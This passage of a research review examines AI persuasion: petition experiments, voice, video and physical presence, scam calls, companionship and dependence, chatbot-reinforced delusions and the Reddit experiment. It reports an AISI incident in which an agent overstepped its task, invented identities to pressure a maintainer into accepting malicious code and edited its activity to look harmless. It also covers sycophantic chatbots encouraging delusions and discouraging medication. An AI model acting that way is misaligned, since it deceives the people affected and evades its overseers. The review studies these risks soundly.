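Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI also affected what people did. In their petition experiments, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the first experiment, participants also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight persuasion strategies:

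| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Any combination of the others, as the AI saw fit | 23.7 points |
| Helping the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Leading the person from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

The other four were making emotional appeals, telling people they are the kind of person who acts, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and giving evidence that individual actions work. Their effects fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points. Facts about the issue came last, although they were among the best ways to change opinions. But in the first experiment, instructions to use facts were about as effective at getting signatures as other instructions, so the evidence that facts are worse at producing action comes mainly from the second experiment.

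Across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, the researchers also found a correlation of only 0.05 between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on whether people signed it. With so few versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, so the result doesn't prove that the two effects are unrelated.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the United States, where chatbots arguing for a candidate mainly changed the preferences of the opponent's supporters but made the candidate's own supporters more likely to say they would vote.

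Someone who already agrees with a cause may need a reason to act now, or help deciding when to act, but doesn't need another statistic about it. Planning and gradual commitment are familiar sales techniques, so persuading people to act may depend more on social skill than arguing about policy does. Yet all eight strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. The researchers suggest that getting people to engage with an AI at all may be a greater obstacle than choosing the right technique.

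### Loyalty, secrecy and costly favours

For the awkward-machine claim, these experiments mean that an AI can change political opinions in a short conversation without relying much on charm. They don't show that AI lacks charm. In the charity experiment, people found Claude more empathetic than professional canvassers. Among fundraising techniques, their ratings of the two differed most on help with making a plan to act.

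A participant gives up nothing by changing her rating of the minimum wage. Suppose an AI instead asks an accounts clerk to send it a confidential file and not tell his manager. He has to consider whether he trusts the AI, what will happen if someone finds out, and whether he can keep lying to his colleagues. Thirty facts about the file won't help him with those questions, and trying that hard to convince him might make him suspicious.

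Charm could matter much more when an AI asks for a large favour. Con artists often spend weeks winning someone's trust before asking for money, because the victim has to keep cooperating after the conversation ends. None of these experiments asked people to keep a secret, side with an AI against someone they knew, or give up something they would miss. The petition results suggest that facts become less useful as a request moves from opinion to action, but they don't show what would persuade someone to do a large favour. To find out, researchers could vary an AI's warmth and its use of facts separately, then ask participants for a favour that takes real effort several days later.

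## Experiments on voice, video and physical presence

In the experiments where AI out-persuaded people, both sides could only type. A fundraiser can normally also use their voice, face and physical presence. If these make persuasion much more effective, AI's lead in writing is a poor guide to how it would do in speech or in person, and communicating only by text limits how persuasive an AI can be, however skilled it is.

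Among humans, video adds little to political persuasion compared with text, but people are far more likely to do a small favour when asked in person. Some AI voices have matched human ones in tests. Physical presence hasn't clearly helped robots as much as it helps people.

### Tone of voice

Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, tested whether people can persuade by changing how they speak without changing the words. In their first experiment, 24 people read the same product review aloud twice, once normally and once trying to get listeners to buy the product. Each listener heard one recording and rated how likely they would be to buy the product. Half the listeners also learned that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

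Across four experiments, a persuasive tone influenced listeners' attitudes and choices. The payment notice helps to show why. A warning should weaken the tone's effect if it works because nobody notices it, but should make little difference if it works because the speaker sounds confident. The results favoured the second explanation. Listeners could notice the attempt and still be influenced, because the speaker seemed more confident and no less sincere. Speakers who were trying to persuade tended to talk louder and vary their volume more.

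People hesitate to dismiss a confident voice as a ploy because they generally think tone is hard to control. This reasoning doesn't apply to a synthetic voice, because a developer can make it sound as sure of a guess as of a fact.

*Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* found in an online experiment that voters choosing between otherwise identical candidates were more likely to pick the one with the lower voice. The maker of an AI can choose its pitch much more freely than a politician can change hers.

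Speech may also remove part of AI's advantage. Elite debaters in the text experiments wrote only about 34 words a minute. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so the same debaters could make their case more than four times as fast by phone. The AI couldn't speed up as much, because nobody can follow 300 words spoken in a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, the two were about equally persuasive. AI's lead over experts would therefore probably shrink on the phone, and tone of voice would probably matter more, though this is a prediction from text-only experiments.

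### AI voices in live calls

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a study by researchers at Brigham Young University, 4,300 people had live phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male- or female-sounding voice. Changing only the voice is hard with human speakers, because men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different.

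The apparent gender of the voice made no overall difference to persuasiveness. But female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices were not. People evidently apply their social expectations to synthetic voices. The experiment compared only AI voices, so it doesn't show whether a call is more persuasive than a written chat, or whether an AI caller is more persuasive than a human one.

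In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) report five field experiments covering 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. Plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing, and gentle or stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

No voice was best everywhere, and the results also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the kind of city, and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. A company could choose a different AI voice for each call and learn from the results, whereas a salesman has only one voice. As with the Brigham Young experiment, the comparison is between AI voices, so it can't show how much AI gains by speaking.

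### Scam calls and cloned voices

In 2026, researchers tested phone scams on 4,100 participants representative of American adults who use the internet. They used human voices and six AI voice systems, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Sesame and ElevenLabs. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, then answered questions about the caller and about whether they would do what the caller asked.

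Across the AI-powered scams, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The rate depended heavily on the scam's story. For each story, the table compares the odds of a "yes" or "unsure" answer with the odds for a fake MasterCard call.

| Scam | Odds compared with the MasterCard scam |
|---|---|
| Gmail account support | No significant difference |
| Request for a donation | About 3 times |
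| Story involving the police and a grandmother | 3.1 times |
| Sister in distress, with a cloned voice | 5.3 times |

The sister scam used voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice. In that scam, 36.1% of participants said they would or might comply, the highest rate. Calculating from the odds gives a rate of about 10% for the MasterCard scam.

The scam with the cloned voice succeeded more than three times as often as the comparison scam, but it also had the most personal story, so this result can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the story. The human-voiced donation scam had a 32.6% success rate without a plea from a relative, which suggests that a good story can achieve almost as much.

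The participants also judged a prepared recording, so they can't have been hearing a relative's voice. Someone who hears what sounds like their sister might react much more strongly, but they might also notice that the caller uses the wrong nickname, or hang up and call their sister back.

Nobody in the experiment received a real call or lost any money. People answering a survey may be calmer than people who think a relative is in danger, or they may be embarrassed to admit that they would fall for a trick. Counting "unsure" as compliance raises the figures, though an unsure person may well refuse. A recording can't respond to a suspicious question, so the experiment tests voices and scripts much more than an AI's skill in conversation. Real frauds involving cloned voices are better evidence of what people do.

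Participants were poor at telling AI callers from human ones. They correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but they also mistook human voices for AI 54% to 76% of the time, depending on the recording. People who used AI often were no better at spotting an AI voice than people who never used it.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tests this question more cleanly by having human speakers and AI voices deliver identical scam scripts. It also varies the urgency, pauses and hesitations in the AI voices. It concludes that the signs people traditionally use to recognise a real person are poorly suited to detecting modern synthetic speech.

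People who mistake an AI for a person don't necessarily do what it asks. In the larger scam experiment, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought it was an AI. This may be partly circular, since someone who has decided to comply will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. But it fits the text experiments, in which the AI seemed more human but persuaded people less when it was slowed down.

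The researchers also estimated whether such calls would be profitable. A human caller on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while three of the six AI systems would make between $1 and $3 an hour. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours and cost $16,120. Even the most profitable system would have to make calls around the clock for 226 days to earn that back.

These estimated profits are small and based on what people said they would do. Scammers can also hire human callers in countries with much lower wages. Still, the estimate shows why an AI voice might spread fraud by being cheaper than a human caller, even if it is no more persuasive.

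### Video

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether video persuades people more than text does. Many people assume so when they worry that realistic fake videos will be especially persuasive. The study's two experiments involved 7,609 Americans and used 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19.

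For each message, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the video, read a transcript or see nothing. The transcript gave every spoken word and described the important images, so both versions contained nearly the same information. Participants who saw either version rated whether the events had happened, and everyone rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim.

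The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened: video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message: video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message: video against text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message: text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

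If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, video would add about 8 points to belief but only 2 or 3 to agreement. For example, someone who watches Senator Bernie Sanders call for free college becomes more confident that he said it, but hardly more likely to agree with him. Across all 72 messages, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

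The title calls video's advantage "minimal", and it is small, but so was the effect of the text. Adding the two together, video moved agreement by about 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, roughly twice as much as text did. However, the text was a transcript, which is dull to read. Wittenberg and colleagues expect that a well-written article would do better, which would make video's lead even smaller.

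Results are mixed on whether health advice works better as video or text. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* describes a trial of online advice on preventing obesity among Dutch adults. People who got either version ate fewer calories than the control group, but only those who got the video version ended up with a lower body mass index. However, *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a review, cites earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. It suggests that reading makes people imagine things for themselves, while watching takes little effort.

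These results suggest that video matters most when persuasion depends on the viewer believing that something happened. A fake clip of a chief executive approving a payment would be more useful to a thief than a fake email, because the employee has to believe that the approval is real. Video would probably add less to a chatbot's explanation of the minimum wage. However, the clips in these experiments were short and couldn't respond to the viewer. A face that looks puzzled when the viewer objects, or pleased when they agree, might have a larger effect.

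### Asking in person

The largest differences between channels come from experiments in which people asked for favours. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers to fill in a questionnaire without pay. Some students approached people on campus, and the others sent emails from their university accounts. Both groups followed similar scripts.

In a second experiment, 60 students asked people to correct the grammar in a document without extra pay. The people they asked had already agreed to do a questionnaire for $1.

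| Favour | People asked by each student | Agreed in person | Agreed by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a questionnaire | 10 | 7.15 | 0.21 |
| Correcting a document | 7 | 5.43 | 2.43 |

In the first experiment, people were 34 times more likely to help when a student asked in person than when the request came by email. But many recipients may never have opened the email, while a request made in person is harder to overlook. The ratio therefore reflects both how likely people were to notice the request and how likely they were to agree once they noticed it.

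The second experiment comes closer to separating them, because everyone counted had responded to the first request. Even so, 78% agreed in person and 35% by email. The email figure is uncertain because only 44 of the 210 people who received emails did the paid questionnaire, and the researchers drew repeatedly from those 44 to create a simulated group of 210. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the people who received emails had signed up beforehand for a paid questionnaire and the people asked in person were passers-by.

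Roghanizad and Bohns give the gaps as 5.2 and 1.9 standard deviations. These figures aren't comparable with the much smaller 0.08 and 0.11 for video, because the standard deviation here measures how much students' totals differed. Each total combines seven or ten answers, so this measure leaves out much of the variation between individual people.

People who got the request in person trusted the student more, felt more empathy for her, and thought refusing would be somewhat more awkward. The students underestimated how much the channel would matter. In both experiments, they predicted about the same success by email as in person.

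Asking in person also works better with friends, who have less reason than strangers to distrust an unexpected email. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes two later experiments by the same researchers, with 490 people asking for help and 1,490 responding. The favour was to proofread half a page of text. Reynolds (2022), in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*, explains that the first experiment compared meeting in person with video calls, audio calls, video messages and audio messages. Meeting in person worked significantly better than any of the others. In the second experiment, audio and video calls both worked better than email.

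People are more likely to agree to another person's request by phone than by email, and more likely still in person, but the researchers found no clear advantage of video over audio. The video result fits the small effect of political video.

Bohns thinks that people often agree to things they would rather not do because they feel bad about refusing in the moment. If so, part of the benefit of being physically present comes from social pressure, which one family of philosophical accounts would treat as a possible form of manipulation. Reynolds points out that the experiments don't establish why presence helps. People may also feel warmer towards someone they meet.

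Meeting in person may also improve people's judgement of each other. Toronto Metropolitan University reports an experiment in which people who had met face to face were much better at predicting what their partner would do than those who had met by video, who did no better than chance even when software corrected their eye contact. Meeting in person would help a human persuader read her target, but it would also help the target recognise a persuader who means to cheat him, so a dishonest persuader might prefer to use video.

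### Robots and screens

A robot's body might give an AI some of the advantages of physical presence. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a body makes robots unusually influential because it triggers people's social instincts. They cite experiments in which people followed health instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet, and spent longer with a robot than with a computer. In another experiment, people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots.

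Reviews generally favour physical robots. In a review by Li, 79% of 39 reported effects favoured a robot that was physically present, and 10% favoured one that wasn't. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects. They may also overstate the advantage of physical presence if researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which the robot made a difference. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) cite Li in *Too good to be true*, but note that other research has found mixed results or better results for virtual robots.

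Getting people to comply with a robot's requests is also harder than getting them to like it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) briefly surveys this research. In one experiment, people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another, people complied more often with a robot security guard if it seemed more human, but several studies found that a human-like design made no significant difference. Giving the robot more authority increased compliance in some experiments and reduced it in others.

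Lebrun and colleagues ran one of the few experiments here that compare a human with a robot both in person and on a screen. A man or a robot offered people a cookie left over from a meal with friends, and in half the cases also offered $2 to anyone who ate it. Online, 466 Americans looked at a photograph and said what they would do. On a New Zealand campus, 224 people met the man or the robot and decided whether to take a real cookie. The table gives the share who accepted, calculated from the study's statistical model.

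| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a photograph | 26% | 12% |
| Robot in a photograph | 53% | 40% |
| Man in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot in person | 61% | 30% |

Adding money to the offer of a cookie made it less attractive in every case, because people suspected a catch. About half of those offered money cited suspicion as a reason for their choice, such as a fear that the cookie was poisoned, compared with a fifth of those offered only a cookie. People distrusted overly generous gifts from both the robot and the man. Those who saw photographs of the $2 offer thought the man was more likely than the robot to have hidden reasons.

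This weakens the argument that people would be safe from a scheming robot because they would see it as a mere machine. People do consider what a robot might intend, but seeing it as a machine may sometimes make them less suspicious of it than of a human stranger.

The man did much better in person than in a photograph. The robot's results hardly changed, and the differences could be due to chance. The comparison has a serious weakness, because the people on campus were mostly students and the cookie was real, while those online were older and only imagined it. Both differences could change how many people say yes, but they apply to the man and the robot alike, so they don't easily explain why only the man did better in person.

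The robot was also much worse at getting people to stop, which the table doesn't show. Of the people who noticed it calling to them, 388 walked on, while only 17 ignored the man. When they are added to the final sample, roughly 10% of those who noticed the robot took its offer, compared with 38% for the man. Once people stopped, the robot did about as well as he did, so this disadvantage reflects a limit of channel more than of skill.

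The robot, a 58-centimetre-tall Nao, couldn't walk up to people, so the researchers put it on a table. A hidden researcher chose when it moved and spoke. Each in-person version of the offer had only 54 to 60 participants, too few to detect a modest effect of presence. The robot was also a novelty. One man came back several times a day to greet it, even after someone told him it wasn't acting by itself. People who become used to robots may find them easier to ignore, or may find it less strange to accept their help.

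Many of the other experiments are older still and used robots that couldn't converse as openly as a language model can, so they are better evidence about the effect of a body than about embodied AI. Researchers have begun to combine bodies with language models. Vonschallen and colleagues cite a 2025 virtual-reality conference paper on how embodiment and personality affect agents run by language models. Experiments with virtual bodies can show what a face and gestures add, but not the effect of a machine being physically present.

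### AI against a skilled person in the room

None of these experiments compared a current AI with a skilled human persuader who was in the same room as the target. The text contests tested good persuaders in a medium they weren't used to, and the experiments on asking in person used students with a script, so neither measured how persuasive an experienced fundraiser is on a doorstep.

In the charity experiment, written conversations raised donations by 21.3p with the AI and 6.6p with a canvasser, so canvassers would have to be more than three times as effective in person as in writing to match the AI. In the document-correcting experiment, people were 2.2 times as likely to agree when asked in person as when asked by email. As a rough estimate, if meeting people multiplied the canvassers' effect by the same amount, they would raise donations by about 15p, which is still less than the AI did.

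But that multiplier isn't reliable. A live chat already has some of the advantages that email lacks, so moving from chat to a face-to-face meeting might add less than moving from email does. On the other hand, experienced canvassers might gain more from meeting in person than students with a script, because they could use their tone of voice, notice hesitation and adapt.

A better experiment would use one charity and randomly assign people to hear from a professional canvasser in person or by phone, or from an AI by phone, by text or through a robot. Comparing the phone calls would show how persuasive the AI's speech is relative to the canvasser's, and comparing the AI's three versions would show how much a voice and a body add. The researchers would need to approach people who hadn't volunteered for a conversation, and count everyone who hung up, closed the chat or walked past. Otherwise,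 the experiment would miss any advantage a persuader has in getting people to listen.

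## What deployed systems show about influence over people

Outside experiments, AI has affected whom people confide in, whether they take prescribed medicine and where they send money. In most documented cases, the system was agreeing with its user or serving a human fraudster. The clearest exception comes from a British government test in July 2026. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software by itself, invented several people to pressure a programmer into approving its code, but the programmer refused.

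### Attachment and dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

Use is higher among the young. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), apparently drawing on the same survey, reports that 13% used an AI companion daily and a third had chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation.

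To find out how such use affects people, Kirk and colleagues made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed simulated feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how much higher participants' ratings were with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

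| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first conversation | 11 points |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth conversation | 4 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points |

The warm versions lost much of their appeal over the month, but people still became more attached to them. These versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. Across all versions, 23% of participants liked the AI less over time but became sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate is one in 11. The pattern comes from trends in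 people's ratings, so it isn't a diagnosis of addiction. Participants had agreed to talk every weekday, whereas an ordinary user who gets bored can stop.

People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, and the warmest version put them off. So an AI can be socially clumsy by being too friendly, but the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the most effective level of warmth.

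In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

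The two studies have conflicting results on whether personal conversations increase dependence. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who talked about whatever they liked. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics. The studies used different comparison groups and different measures. Fang and colleagues asked about distress and need, while Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the AI's advice.

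### Users' campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence on it, for instance in creative work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many others objected to losing the right to choose. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief for a public audience. The campaign lasted, however, and *The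 User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model does not aim to survive. People campaign to save television programmes and chocolate bars, which have no aims. GPT-4o was pleasant, and at times so flattering that OpenAI withdrew one update.

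An agreeable chatbot strengthens the inclinations each user already has, so it might encourage one person to leave a job and another to stay. A system with a goal of its own would push different people in the same direction, including those who started out opposed. The #keep4o users all wanted the same thing, but the fact that they liked the model is enough to explain that. Better evidence of a goal would be private conversations in which GPT-4o brought up its own retirement and asked users to campaign against it. Lai and Wu studied public posts, which can't show whether this happened.

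The developer's interests can also shape how a model influences people, even if the model has no goal. Kirk and colleagues point out that the preference ratings used in training usually come from single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. A company could therefore train a model that encourages attachment without anyone planning it.

The users' influence over OpenAI had limits. Their first protest kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again before the second withdrawal, but OpenAI went ahead with it.

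### Reinforced delusions

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after a message expressing friendship or romantic interest.

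The logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events in them. But many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so they can't rule out that chatbots flatter people just as often in conversations that do no harm.

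*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that constant agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. A simpler calculation illustrates this. Suppose a man thinks his new theory of physics has a 10% chance of being right, and that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a right theory as a wrong one. If he treats each compliment as independent evidence, one raises his estimate to 18% and five raise it to 78%. If the chatbot actually praises every theory, its compliments are not evidence, but he would have to know that to discount them.

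Individual cases show how hard it is to identify the cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who went to an emergency department about a week after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He had been talking at length with GPT-4o, which told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It gave some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but it also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

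Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his psychosis and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. His refusal of the medicine is stronger evidence of influence, because he cited the chatbot's advice as a reason. But he also believed he had had a spiritual awakening, and might have refused treatment anyway.

Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her chat log went back three months, but when she arrived at hospital she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) had psychosis before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that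 chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin put the first group at 560,000 people, which implies that the second is about 1.2 million.

These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because psychosis and mania also occur in people who never use it. OpenAI also warns that detecting rare events produces false alarms. Suppose 2 users in 10,000 have symptoms and the software finds both, but also wrongly flags 5 of the other 9,998. It would flag 7 users, or 0.07%, and 5 of them would have no symptoms.

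How much a chatbot reinforces delusions depends partly on its design. Clinicians comparing answers in difficult mental-health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the comparison and has a stake in the result because it faces lawsuits over users' mental health.

### Fraud by video and text

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about HK$200 million, or roughly US$25 million, in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said the employee had been suspicious of an email about a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call and stopped doubting, because the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues seemed to be on it. The people on the call were deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI.

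The police believed that the criminals had prepared the fake footage beforehand from publicly available video. If so, people devised the plan and the story and used AI to produce the faces and voices. The theft is strong evidence that AI can help a fraudster impersonate people convincingly, but weak evidence about AI's own social skill. It also fits the experiments in which video mainly made people more confident that an event was real. Nobody can tell whether an ordinary phone call from a good impersonator would have worked too.

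Romance scams depend much more on conversation. The fraudster spends weeks winning someone's affection by text, then recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations and found that scam organisations already use language models widely. They estimate that 87% of the work consists of routine conversational tasks that AI could take over, but this figure doesn't measure how much has already been automated.

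The same researchers ran a week-long experiment in which participants exchanged messages with human operators and an AI without knowing which was which. Participants trusted the AI more and did what it asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. This is better evidence about building trust than a ten-minute chat about the minimum wage or the cloned-voice experiments, in which participants only said what they would do. But nobody in the experiment risked their savings, and a week is short for a romance scam. It is unclear how many real victims have dealt with an AI from the first message to the last payment.

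### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award it a "delta". From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments without telling anyone on the forum. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

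The researchers' draft gave these success rates:

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details inferred from the poster's history | 18% |
| AI without personal details | 17% |
| AI trained to write like the forum's successful commenters | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

According to the draft, AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. If the rates are right, personal details made hardly any difference, as in the large British experiments.

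However, the comparison with people is weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to an AI or a human commenter, so the AI may have replied to people who were easier to persuade, or replied sooner. Many human users comment to joke, ask a question or add a detail rather than to win a delta, which lowers the human average. The researchers also checked each AI comment before posting it. The draft never went through peer review, and after the protests the researchers agreed not to publish it.

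Some of the AI accounts also invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers might give an argument about sexual violence more weight if they think a survivor wrote it, so the success rates reflect both the AI's skill and the effect of lying. Inventing these identities would count as manipulation if manipulation includes trickery.

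The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. People had posted personal views in a forum that banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers used software to infer their age, sex and politics from what they had written elsewhere. The researchers replied that telling people would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

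Despite its faults, the experiment has an advantage over studies with paid volunteers, because the posters were following their ordinary habits and could ignore any comment. Some still gave deltas to an AI, apparently without noticing that it was one. But they had come to a forum for people willing to change their minds, which makes them easier to persuade than most people.

### Persuasion that nobody requested

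The Reddit accounts had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit from April 2026, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra looked for persuasive techniques in AI answers to people who only wanted information or advice. They turned popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. They told the model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest.

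Although the models were not told to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies used at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones. In conversations about mental health, the models encouraged the user in 53% of replies. People used negative emotions and their own experiences more often than the models did, and only people made threats.

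The result of almost 100% is less alarming than it sounds. The list of techniques includes giving reasons, evidence and encouragement, so it would be hard to write a helpful answer without using any of them. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. Another AI counted the techniques. A language model played the users, so the audit couldn't measure whether real people changed their minds. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades.

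When the models were told to persuade, they encouraged users to reflect in fewer than 4% of replies, compared with about 21% without that instruction. They also relied more on framing, or presenting an issue in a way that favours one side. Their ordinary answers therefore differed from deliberate persuasion, and the audit gives no reason to think that the models were secretly pursuing a goal of their own.

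### The agent that pressed a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a different kind of case in August 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, went outside the task and tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

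The agent needed approval from the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It researched them and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

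AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Unlike a flattering companion, this agent was trying to get someone to do something they had good reason not to do. It used deception to try to complete the task AISI had set, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The incident is not evidence that the agent wanted power or survival.

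The conditions were unusual, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and hadn't told the agents to avoid contacting people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task, although agents also broke the limits in runs without this fault. AISI can't yet say when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people, or whether it thought they were part of the test. AISI plans an independent review, but declined interviews with Scientific American.

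The agent planned a social approach and adapted when it met resistance, which takes more than answering a questionnaire correctly, but it failed to persuade the maintainer. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate its success rate, especially since a maintainer's job is to be suspicious of unfamiliar code and this one could inspect the code directly. Someone asked to share a document or introduce a colleague would have much less to check.

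### Cases that nobody reports

Most of these cases became public because someone noticed a problem and had a reason to speak. Nobody reports an agent's message if it is clumsy and the recipient deletes it, or if it works and the recipient never learns who wrote it.

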